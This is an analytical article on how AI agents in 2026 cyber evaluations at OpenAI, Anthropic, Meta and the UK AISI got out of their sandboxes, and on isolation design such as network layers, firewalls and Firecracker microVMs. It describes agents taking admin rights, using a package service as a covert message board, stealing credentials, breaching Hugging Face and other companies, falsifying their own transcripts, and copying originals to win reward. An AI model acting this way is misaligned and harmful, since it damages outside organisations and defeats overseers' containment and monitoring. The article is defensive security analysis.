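# Isolation, privilege separation and completion checks in AI agent evaluations

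## The OpenAI evaluation that reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line, that it uses over many steps. These agents were trying to get a passing score on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which the agent is given a known weakness in a program and must produce a working attack on it. Nobody had asked them to attack a real company. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration in the OpenAI* (2026) gave an outside account of the agents' behaviour the same day. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days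 at OpenAI with the records.

### A usable computer behind a guarded network

OpenAI ran each test in its own container, an isolated group of processes that shares the host machine's operating-system kernel. Inside the container, the agent had a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install software. A test of hacking skill needs such tools because an agent can't demonstrate much without them. OpenAI controlled network access separately, from outside the container, because workloads had different needs. Some ran with no internet access, while others required limited browsing or software downloads.

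Most programming work relies on libraries from public registries, but a container that connects directly to those registries has a path to the outside world. OpenAI therefore ran its own copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package repository, and had the containers download packages from it. Artifactory fetched the packages from outside, which reduced the containers' direct contact with the internet and made installation more reliable. Many workloads logged in to it with one shared credential, which OpenAI had issued so that agents could get their packages. A separate web cache let some workloads read web pages under central rules.

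OpenAI deliberately ran the evaluation without the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests in its products, because it wanted to find the most a model could do. This is reasonable, since a model that refuses half the tasks looks less capable than it is, but it leaves the environment as the main barrier between the agent and everyone else. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) reviews this incident alongside a separate disclosure from Anthropic and concludes that the evaluation environment "is itself part of the security boundary".

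The design had two boundaries, the container and the network. The package service connected across both, since every container with package access could reach it and it could reach the internet.

### From the first notes to the outage

OpenAI's investigators later dated the first file that an agent left in the package service to 20 April. On 8 May an agent in a training run got a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because the source files were on Google Drive, which the agent could not access. The agent worked on the task for a long time, tried and failed to reach the files through the package service, and accidentally left a file there. On 12 May another agent, which lacked a protein database, deliberately left a note in the service asking for the missing file. From 13 May other agents were finding such notes and adding their own, using the service as a message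 board.

Up to this point the board required no vulnerability, because the agents used the credential OpenAI had given them and the permissions that came with it. The boundary between runs failed. The containers kept the processes of different runs apart, but the service behind them gave each run a space that it could write to and every other run could read.

The network boundary failed on 26 May. Some agents got the package service to reach the internet on their behalf. Others, on a workload that had the web cache, used it to write to Hugging Face with access tokens that strangers had left exposed online. (OpenAI found no link between this and the July break-in.) The controls limited which machines a container could contact directly, but not what a permitted service would then do for it. Nothing restricted which destinations the package service could reach, or limited the web cache to reading.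 Around the same time, more than six weeks before the July break-in, an OpenAI team noticed an agent on the message board and some forbidden internet access.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run used the ordinary shared credential to gain administrator rights over the package service and created accounts there that would outlast their runs. The service separated users from administrators but did not reliably check whether whoever made a request had the authority to make it. Many workloads held the same credential, so any of them could have exploited the flaw.

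The next day, 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders correctly traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation that was using the package service as a message board and as a stepping stone through the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists this decision first among the missed signals, and OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The staff had detected the activity and broadly diagnosed it, but the response process had no rule requiring them to stop a run after such a diagnosis. Stopping this one would probably have brought the full investigation forward by a week, although it would not have repaired the service.

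The agents kept their administrator access until 4 July, when their traffic overloaded the service and caused an outage. The responders returned, and this time they found the unauthorised account and signs of a full compromise. On 5 and 6 July OpenAI took the service offline, built a new one, removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable paths, restricted the kinds of request agents could make, and reported the flaw to JFrog. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand that agents in separate runs were communicating with one another, or why that mattered. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

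The repair fixed the flaw the agents had used to become administrators. But many runs could still reach the rebuilt service at once, and it still had its own internet access.

### From the restart to containment

Shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached a public web page through the rebuilt service. By that evening they had a new message board. Removing the shared credential had not prevented the new board because, as METR found, agents could post to it with only the permissions needed to install packages.

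On 9 July an agent gained full control of the virtual machine in which its container ran, and that night a second agent did the same. The container boundary had failed, and because a container shares a kernel with the machine around it, code that gets past that boundary meets no further barrier. The second agent then tried to contact the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt as designed, but the agent got around them through the package service.

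The agents next gained access to other organisations' systems. On 9 July they took over an application that a customer of the cloud provider Modal had put online without a login, and used it as a base. They did not breach Modal's own isolation. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. By the afternoon of 11 July agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's production servers, eventually 41 of them, and in under 13 hours they went from one server process to administrative access across several clusters. They downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, and reported that the only customer content the agents had opened was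 five datasets with apparent links to ExploitGym or to CyberGym, a similar benchmark.

Hugging Face cut the intruders off on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 17 July OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the incident had affected its data.

OpenAI discovered its own part in the incident through a different set of agents. On 19 July, agents broke out of a package service container, took over its host machine and moved into OpenAI's cloud systems, where they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the company's own monitoring tool. The container boundary had failed again because it had no separate kernel. The internal network also lacked segmentation, so the agents could use what they found on one machine to get into others. In another run the same day, agents running on a different internal model regained administrator access with key material that earlier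 agents had left in readable storage. An expiry on these credentials would have made the stolen copies useless.

An alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July flagged unusual use of identities, and by 17:37 responders were stopping ExploitGym runs. On 20 July, 23 days after the alert of 27 June, they blocked the evaluation altogether, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories that had carried messages, and cut all outbound network access from research containers. They also found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, which Hugging Face matched to its own investigation.

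### Transitive access

The route out of OpenAI's environment was an example of transitive access, which means reaching a forbidden system through a permitted service that can itself reach it. Forbidding a container to contact the internet blocks only the direct connection, and the container may still get there through other systems. Here, the container could contact the package service, which could contact the internet. The only safeguard on that route was the expectation that the service would forward nothing but package requests.

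The package repository had become part of the trusted computing base, the set of components that must all work correctly for a protection to hold, although nobody had decided that it should. A repository is a large application with many features, which makes it harder to test than a short firewall rule that an engineer can check in minutes. Few people would choose one to contain a system built to find software flaws. OpenAI similarly concluded that blocking direct internet access is not enough when workloads can reach and exploit shared services, cloud infrastructure or private network links.

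One remedy is to remove the package service's outbound access and stock it beforehand with approved packages. Another is to let it reach only a short list of registries, through a firewall it cannot alter. With either remedy, an agent that needs an unforeseen library will fail for a reason unrelated to its skill. OpenAI had accepted the package service to avoid that kind of failure.

### Runs that could talk to each other

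The same reasoning applies to the message board. Runs can pass messages through any store that one can change and another can read, whatever its purpose. Removing write permission may not close the channel. A mirror that fetches on demand keeps traces of what its users have requested, so a request can change what the mirror stores. METR found that agents could notice one another's ordinary package installations before any of them had tried to communicate. A run is isolated only if it has its own instance of the service, or a copy that nobody can change once the run has begun.

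Normally an agent's discoveries are lost when its run ends, and the next agent starts from nothing. The message board preserved them, so when one agent found a way out of its container, the others could in effect escape too. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted to it. Over the following days, agents divided up the work, kept shared tools and handed over notes when their budgets ran low. METR judged that the group reached milestones that even very long-lived single agents probably could not have reached, partly because some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task to learn something for the others.

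The message board and the improvised internet access had also both existed while the internal research model behind most of the attack was being trained. OpenAI later reviewed the training records and found that probing of out-of-bounds infrastructure increased over one of the runs that contributed to the model, and that this probing sometimes earned reward. In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. It found that it could write into the environment where the original was stored, copied the original into its submission, and received the reward. Gaps like this in a training environment do lasting damage because they reinforce the model's tendency to look for them.

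### Unsolved tasks, and what the agents wanted

Most of the agents on the message board had a task that may have had no solution. OpenAI reported that no model, over many attempts, had ever correctly answered 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

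Some of that ratio may reflect time, since agents on hopeless tasks keep going for longer and OpenAI found that the chance of joining the board could rise with the amount of reasoning an agent did. Either way, the pressure came from the hopeless tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) has a heading for this problem, "Difficult tasks without a safe exit". An agent that could report a task as impossible without penalty would have less reason to try to get around its isolation, provided it used that option.

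ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the targets are impossible to attack through the intended weakness, a figure METR cites. That would be roughly 270 to 360 tasks, more than the 198 that nobody has solved. The two figures can both be correct if some passing answers did not use the intended weakness, and OpenAI's setup did not check whether they did. For comparison, the best configurations in the benchmark's published results solved 157 and 120 tasks, according to Siddik.

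METR counted roughly 1,200 agents, out of tens of thousands launched, and more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model.

The accounts differ on motive. OpenAI described agents that "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", and Hugging Face's investigators also thought the intruder was after reference solutions. METR instead thought the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how their runs would be checked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags, the strings that count as proof of a successful attack. They did not submit them because they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a scorer would go through their transcripts and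 disqualify anyone who had got the flag by the wrong route. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed at once.

I would not treat METR's reading as certain, but it rests on the better evidence.

The investigators studied the agents' reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts, but the volume forced them to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. They said they could not rule out errors or even deception in its analysis. The agents may also have had mixed motives, since the search for Hugging Face credentials began with an agent seeking access to a restricted dataset of other agents' attempts at CyberGym. If METR is right, locking away the answer key would not have removed the reason for the attack, because the agents would still have had a motive to steal information about how the grading works.

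The agents' belief that a scorer was watching also led them to put great effort into falsifying their own transcripts. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its set, in which the record showed a command or an output other than the real one. All the cases it found were small tests. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. That statement is in tension with METR's finding, which implies that the agents could reach part of the machinery that carried out their commands, so the record was not independent of the activity it recorded.

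### How much a second layer buys

Some simple arithmetic shows why OpenAI's remedies emphasize independent layers so strongly. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has published a measured escape rate for this environment.

If each run has a 0.1% chance of escaping a single barrier, and 1,200 runs are independent of one another, the chance that all of them stay inside is 0.999 to the power 1,200, or about 30%. The chance of at least one escape is therefore about 70%. With a second, independent barrier that has the same failure rate, the chance that a given run gets through both is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, and the chance of at least one escape in 1,200 runs falls to about 0.12%. At 20,000 runs, closer to the scale METR described, an escape is practically certain with one barrier, but the chance is only about 2% with two independent barriers.

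This gain depends entirely on the two barriers failing independently. If one in a hundred of the first barrier's failures comes from a weakness that also opens the second, the figure for 1,200 runs rises from 0.12% to about 1.3%. If one in ten does, it rises to about 11%. If the barriers share every weakness, the second adds nothing and the figure returns to 70%.

Agents in OpenAI's environment reached the internet on 8 July, a day before the first recorded break-out from a container that month. They used the package service to cross the network boundary from inside the container, so the container added no layer of protection on that path.

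The runs were not independent either. In the illustration, 1,200 runs behind one barrier produce 1.2 escapes on average, but a flaw in a shared service is present for all the runs or none of them. Once the agents had a message board, hundreds of them could use what one had discovered. Separating the layers makes a first escape less likely, and keeping the runs apart also limits how many more follow.

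### The changes, and who has checked them

OpenAI's report of 26 August describes a new architecture designed on the assumption that any one workload, service or machine may be compromised. Several parts were unfinished at that date.

| Change | Failure it answers | State on 26 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machines for all high-risk or untrusted model code | Agents broke out of containers on 9 and 19 July | Required for all research container workloads since 20 July |
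| Two separate network layers, at the sandbox and at the cluster, which workloads cannot alter | The direct block held, but one path led round it | Described as in force for high-risk code; wider limits on outbound access still under way |
| Supporting services isolated, restricted or replaced | The package service joined runs to each other and to the internet | Package service removed from research containers; work on other services under way |
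| Repeated testing, with OpenAI's own models as attackers | Routes out stayed open from May to July | First assessments running; continuous testing in development |
| Rapid shutdown by workload, agent or task type | The run continued after the alert of 27 June | Tooling in development |

The virtual machines address the container failures by giving each sandbox its own kernel, but they would not have closed the route through the package service. The second and third rows matter more for closing that route, as does OpenAI's new ban on both direct and transitive internet access for high-risk workloads.

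Alongside the shutdown tooling, OpenAI now pages staff about severe alerts at any hour and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. That rule would have stopped the run of 27 June. OpenAI also reported from preliminary experiments that its coding product's system prompt and harness can reduce its models' propensity to compromise outside infrastructure to under 1% of the baseline. This reduction is useful, but it does not protect against an agent that ignores the prompt.

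Independent checks have so far covered other things. By agreement, METR's investigation excluded the safeguards and the planned repairs. OpenAI engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings and help identify improvements, but this falls short of a published test of those improvements. METR and Redwood reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system in a pilot from 21 July to 11 August. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes when they published on 22 October.

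OpenAI has also tested its expanded monitoring system by replaying the recorded July activity through it. The replay produced an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is encouraging, though OpenAI knew what to look for because it tested the system on the incident that prompted it.

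In September, a model in training reached the live internet through a misconfigured part of the network. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI on 16 November, appears to describe the same episode, which he dates to 20 September. International Business Times UK reports his allegation, which no court has tested, that nothing stopped the run automatically and that it continued for another two hours before reviewers intervened. In response, OpenAI told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified.

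If the allegation is accurate, the weakness of 27 June remained, though it had shrunk from weeks to hours. A single misconfiguration should not have been enough to allow the escape if two independent network layers were in place. Either that training run lacked the second layer or both layers depended on the same setting.

In November OpenAI announced agreements to give four outside evaluators, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, deep access to its internal models and systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists their assignments, which cover alignment, monitoring, the analysis of models during training, and whether safeguards would detect a model that covertly worked against its developer. None of these assignments is a test of the virtual machines, the two network layers or the supporting services, and nobody outside OpenAI appears to have published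 such a test.

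## Evaluations connected to the live internet

OpenAI's agents had to get past a network boundary to reach Hugging Face. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI also had incidents in 2026 in which there was no such boundary, because the test machines were unintentionally connected to the internet. These incidents all happened in environments built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks before release. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent receives a fictional scenario and must break into a simulated machine to retrieve a flag.

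### Anthropic's three incidents, then a fourth

OpenAI's first disclosure, on 21 July, led Anthropic to search its own records for agents that had reached the internet from a supposedly sealed test. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published a week later, reported that in six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, agents had broken into the real systems of three organisations.

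The machines were online, although the agent's prompt described its environment as a simulation without internet access, and Anthropic believed this too. Anthropic attributed the error to a misunderstanding with Irregular and a misconfiguration that neither company had noticed.

In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose infrastructure the agent then entered. In the last run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Anthropic had made contact with two of the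 three organisations by 30 July, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set of runs with internet access that its first scan had missed. One of them contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, and found nothing else as severe. The January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The Office of Representative Casar had already objected that an April incident went unnoticed for about three months, and that Anthropic's own systems might never have caught it.

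Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Anthropic had mostly reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the fact, and a reviewer who reads a random 1% of them has about a 6% chance of seeing any of the six. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* similarly reports that fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations went wrong, usually after hundreds of turns, in records already full of legitimate attack activity. This is a fair explanation of why transcripts are hard to monitor, but it explains less about the network logs. If an environment is supposed to be offline, any connection from it to a public address is a fault, so a reviewer can count such connections without judging what the agent intended.

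Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) concedes that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. By then, Anthropic had paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and built a classifier that watches runs live. If the classifier detects an aggressive attempt to probe the environment or an unexpected internet connection, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic later found that its live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents. A different monitor, which reads the agent's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. A monitor therefore needs information about the network from a source other than the agent.

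### The other customers

Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI models had been involved in the same way. According to OpenAI (2026), the models were given instructions for a fictional target and told they had no internet access, but they exploited a real website whose domain matched the target's name. One model also found and used credentials to operate the site. Irregular had identified no impact beyond the site's own data and paused the evaluations.

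Meta's disclosure followed on 5 August. A Meta spokesperson quoted in Willison's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) said a misconfiguration by Irregular had inadvertently given one of Meta's models internet access. The model was Muse Spark 1.1, and Meta did not name the company that the model had breached. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) adds that Meta had not confirmed a press report that the model altered the company's internal environment, and had released no full incident report. Without a full report, it was unclear who noticed the breach and when. In a letter two days after the disclosure, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned Meta's sandboxing, its real-time detection and its procedure for authorising tests with reduced safeguards.

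Irregular described all the disclosures as one underlying issue that came from a single evaluation scenario. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's account, in which each of the first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. The computer scientist Alan Woodward objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that a shared cause does not make several incidents into one. The article also noted that Irregular had given no total count.

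Woodward also found that Irregular had given three different explanations for the matching name. It blamed human oversight, said the real domain was little known, and noted that new domains can appear after a test is designed. Irregular's proposal to recheck names continuously would directly address only the last. Blocking internet access addresses all three, because a matching name does no harm if the agent cannot reach the real domain. According to Semafor, Irregular has since cut off internet access entirely for the models it tests.

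### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions like those of a capable human attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in July that compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where agents practise attacks. The runs used seven models, including Mythos 5 in 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 35. Each agent worked in a virtual machine, and AISI switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

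In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these across nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are poor estimates of how each model would behave elsewhere, because the runs influenced one another. Most of the activity came from one agent, which left public messages and working material that later agents found and used.

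In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public open-source project, and a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm, though it acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. The activity began on 25 July. General security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers on 28 July, and AISI stopped the runs within about an hour. AISI had no real-time monitoring designed for this evaluation.

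The prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not. But OpenAI reported that the prompt did not explicitly state how they could use the open internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted limits. This belief can't fully explain the behaviour, because AISI saw similar behaviour in runs where the agent had what it needed to solve the task properly.

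About one in 12 AISI runs included an unsanctioned action, compared with fewer than one in 10,000 of Irregular's simulations. The gap suggests that a low rate in one test is weak evidence of a low rate in another. It does not establish that deliberate access is more dangerous than accidental access, because the tasks and the mix of models differed. AISI now requires a specific justification before it grants internet access, and is building finer network controls and live monitoring into its ranges.

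### Why the virtual machine made no difference

No agent tried to break out of AISI's virtual machines or attack the institute's own systems, but the agents still acted against people outside.

When a program in a virtual machine sends data over the network, the data first goes to a simulated network card. The hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, passes it to the host computer. The host's network software looks up the route for the destination address and forwards the data. If that route is open, the data reaches the internet with every component working correctly.

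The hypervisor is meant to keep the agent's code out of the host's memory and the other virtual machines. The network configuration determines which addresses the agent can contact, so a stronger hypervisor does not protect an environment whose network is open by mistake. Similarly, OpenAI's containers did not block the path through the package service.

### Instructions, firewalls, routes and cables

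Text in the prompt is the weakest way to keep an agent off the internet. The prompts in the Irregular cases falsely described the network. This description didn't forbid anything, and it gave the agent a reason to treat real systems as simulated. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models had called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning. It later withdrew its strong claims about what the models had believed. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident on its own, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run itself, the model clearly identified such evidence as real in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions.

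Anthropic also tested an actual instruction by replaying the Mythos 5 run from points near the harmful actions, with an added message that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when that message was the last thing it had read, in 55% when there was one turn in between, and in 40% when there were three. Without the message it never stopped. The original run had about 1,900 actions, so for most of it an instruction given at the beginning would have been far back in the record. The experiment did not measure that case, but the trend suggests that such an instruction would be less effective than a recent one.

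Anthropic now asks its partners to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment. This takes little effort and seems to help. Unlike the other three controls in the table, though, it depends on the agent choosing to comply.

| Control | What keeps traffic inside | What undoes it |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | The agent's compliance | The agent misreads or disregards it |
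| Firewall rule | Software on a working path drops forbidden traffic | Someone omits a rule or makes one too broad |
| Missing route | The network has no onward path for the traffic | Someone attaches a gateway or a second connection |
| Physically separate network | No cable or radio link joins the two networks | Someone connects a device that belongs to both |

A firewall leaves the network route to the internet in place, so it works only if its rules are correct. It is safer to block everything by default, because a forgotten rule then blocks a legitimate download instead of allowing access to the internet. If the route itself is removed, a badly written firewall rule can't restore that access. Both controls have to be outside the virtual machine, because an agent with administrator rights inside it can change its settings.

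In a cloud data centre, though, firewall rules and routes are often entries in the same management software, so one faulty template could open both. A physically separate network avoids this because changing a software setting can't add a physical connection.

### When the model runs somewhere else

A physically separate network is simplest when the model runs inside it. A developer can run its own models this way, and anyone can do the same with a model whose weights are public. An outside evaluator, however, usually reaches an unreleased model through an API, an interface for sending requests to remote servers. To run that model inside a separate network, the developer would have to hand over the weights or the evaluator would have to work on the developer's premises.

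Staff also cannot carry the data across by hand, because the agent needs a reply from the model before each new step, and a run like the Mythos 5 one would need about 1,900 exchanges. A link that physically permits traffic in only one direction fails too, because requests have to go out and replies have to come back.

The practical compromise is to separate the model's connection from the agent's code. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes running the actions a model requests inside a sandbox. The harness, the program that passes requests between the model and its tools, can then run outside the sandbox and contact the remote model, so the machine that runs the agent's code needs no network route. But the harness connects to both the sandbox and the remote model, which makes it part of the trusted computing base, and the networks are no longer physically separate.

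Some agents come as complete programs that have to run inside the sandbox and contact the model from there. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes a test of one such agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox whose only outside connections at first were internal proxies to language models. AISI asked the agent to learn as much as it could about its surroundings. The agent identified AISI by name and inferred an employee's full name from the settings. One request to the model service returned more than a thousand names of fine-tuned models, which the agent used to reconstruct a timeline of AISI's research. AISI restricted the sandbox further after each round, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to recover the same information.

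OpenClaw had instructions to look for information, so the experiment shows what was available, not how often an agent would look for it. It does show that a connection meant only for the model can also carry much other information. The proxy should accept only requests for the model's next output and refuse everything else, including requests for lists of models. If the remote service can search the web on the model's behalf, the proxy has to block that feature too, or the agent has transitive access again. Anthropic's rules for partners allow the connection to the model's API as the only default exception and require the keys for it to stay outside the environment.

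A closed network also has disadvantages. Evaluators have to load every tool and software library beforehand, and Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of testing. It also argues that internet access is sometimes essential for realism, because real attackers use the internet. Copying selected websites into the closed network would recover some of that realism, but only for the sites evaluators thought to include.

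### Checking the boundary before a run

In every Irregular case, the prompt did not match the network configuration, and nobody compared the two. Siddik recommends that evaluators list every path by which traffic can leave and test each one before the run. Anthropic now requires partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation, and to have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox. The model first analyses the configuration and then tries to escape, under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.

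Alibaba's *RECREATIONWORLD* (2026) helps show what such a check has to cover, because the boundary there protects the score. Agents receive a running application and have to recreate it from what they observe while using it. Hidden tests then compare the two versions. The applications come from open-source projects, so an agent that could download the original code, or read it on its own machine, could pass by submitting a copy.

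Each run gets its own worker, a machine that has fixed software versions and isn't shared with other tasks. The developers withhold the original implementation where the platform permits, and scoring starts on a fresh machine so nothing left over from the agent's run can affect it. The agent still needs to use the running application, so the boundary has to let it click through the program without giving it access to the program's code.

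A check of this boundary is informative only if it runs on the agent's own worker, with the same user account, permissions and network settings. An administrator's account might read files that the agent can't, which would raise a false alarm. A test from a neighbouring machine might find the internet blocked when the agent's own connection is open. The check would try to open the protected files and contact outside addresses. If any attempt succeeded, evaluators would discard the run and rebuild the worker. Checking every run matters because a fault may affect only some workers. If one worker in 1,000 is misconfigured, a spot check of 100 has only about a 10% chance of including a faulty one.

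The check should also confirm that the agent can reach its intended targets. Two of Anthropic's incidents began when the agent had trouble reaching its simulated target and looked elsewhere. Anthropic now asks partners to confirm that every challenge is solvable, and AISI has added a similar check.

A single test connection would probably have exposed the fault in Irregular's matching-name scenario, where Anthropic says the container had direct internet access. The Mythos 5 incident would have been harder to catch because the agent reached the internet at about its 30th action, using credentials it had found inside the exercise. A check run with only the agent's starting permissions could have passed. An evaluator would have to repeat the test from every machine in the exercise, with every credential the agent might find there, to detect that path.

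Such checks also find only the paths they test. A test of web connections doesn't cover other kinds of traffic, and a test of direct connections would not have revealed the route through OpenAI's package service. Conditions can also change after the test. RecreationWorld allows a run up to 20 hours, during which a service may restart with different settings or someone may change a firewall rule. Repeating the check during the run and at the end makes it more likely that such changes are caught. If a later check fails, discarding the run still protects a benchmark score, but in a hacking test the agent may already have reached someone else's systems.

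## Firecracker: a separate virtual machine for each agent

A firewall on the host doesn't protect against an agent that controls the host, as some of OpenAI's agents did in July. OpenAI has since required virtual machines, each with its own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel no longer gives an agent direct access to the host.

Virtual machines traditionally took seconds to start and used a lot of memory, which made containers attractive for short jobs. Firecracker, an open-source program from Amazon Web Services (AWS), cut much of that startup time and memory use. AWS built it for Lambda, a service that runs small programs for hundreds of thousands of customers on shared servers. Firecracker creates microVMs, which are small virtual machines, each with its own kernel and very few simulated devices. Several companies that rent out sandboxes for AI agents now use microVMs too.

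### What a container shares with its host

The Linux kernel restricts the processes in a container in several ways. Namespaces give the group its own view of processes, users and network interfaces. Control groups cap its use of the processor and memory. A changed root directory hides the rest of the file system. A filter called seccomp-bpf limits which system calls the processes can make. System calls are the requests a program sends to the kernel to open a file, send data or start another program. In *Firecracker* (2020), the AWS engineers Agache, Brooker and colleagues rate this filter as the most important of these security boundaries.

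All of these restrictions are features of one kernel, and the agent's programs call that kernel directly. A strict filter exposes less of the kernel but breaks software. Agache and colleagues cite a count in which a trivial Linux program needs 15 system calls and a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224. An agent that compiles code, runs databases and installs packages will need a large share of those 224. Agache and colleagues also cite a study that found that only 3% of kernel bugs were in frequently used code. The rarely used calls that an evaluator permits in case a tool needs them may therefore account for much of the risk.

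Containers also vary in how strict their restrictions are. UT Austin's lecture slides, *OS isolation*, compare two containers started with the same tool. One has no network, a read-only copy of the submitted code, and fixed limits on memory and processes, while the other exposes the host's entire file system. UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reports that in its SandboxEscapeBench test, leading models told to escape often broke out of containers with common configuration mistakes, and that every successful escape used an already known weakness.

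### Following one memory access

In a virtual machine, the processor itself enforces part of the boundary. Suppose a program inside one reads a value from memory.

KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that manages virtual machines, switches the processor into guest mode before the program runs. The program and the virtual machine's own kernel (the guest kernel) then run directly on the processor at close to full speed. Certain operations make the processor stop the guest and return control to KVM.

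The program refers to memory by a virtual address. The processor looks this up in the guest kernel's page tables, which translate it into an address that the guest treats as physical. The processor then looks up that address in a second set of tables, which KVM maintains and the guest cannot change. These give the real location in the machine's memory and specify whether the guest may read it, write to it or run code from it. If the second set has no suitable entry, the processor leaves guest mode and KVM takes over. KVM may supply a page that belongs to the guest's memory but had not yet been allocated, or handle the access as a request to a device or as an error.

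An agent with administrator rights inside the virtual machine can rewrite the guest's page tables, but it can't use them to reach the host's memory, because every address they produce passes through the second set of page tables. In a container, an agent that takes over the kernel controls the page tables of every process on the host.

The extra translation takes time. If both sets of tables have four levels, a lookup can take up to 24 memory reads instead of four, because the processor also has to translate the locations of the guest's tables. The processor caches recent translations, so most memory accesses skip this lookup.

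The processor enforces the second set of tables even if their contents are wrong. A bug in KVM, the software that maintains those tables, can therefore open a security hole that the hardware will not detect.

### Following one device request

When the program saves a file, the guest kernel works out which blocks of its virtual disk to change, writes a description of the request into a queue in its own memory, and signals the disk. The signal takes the processor out of guest mode, and KVM notifies Firecracker, which runs on the host as an ordinary process, one for each microVM. Firecracker reads the description, checks that the memory and disk positions are valid, and calls the host's kernel to write the data to the file that serves as the virtual disk. It then marks the request as complete and sends the guest an interrupt.

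The hardware does little to protect most of this path. It stops the guest from operating the host's disk directly, but Firecracker still has to interpret a request whose contents the agent can choose. A mistake in the code that interprets the request could give the agent influence over the Firecracker process. Every simulated device adds more of this code, so the risk grows with the number and complexity of the devices.

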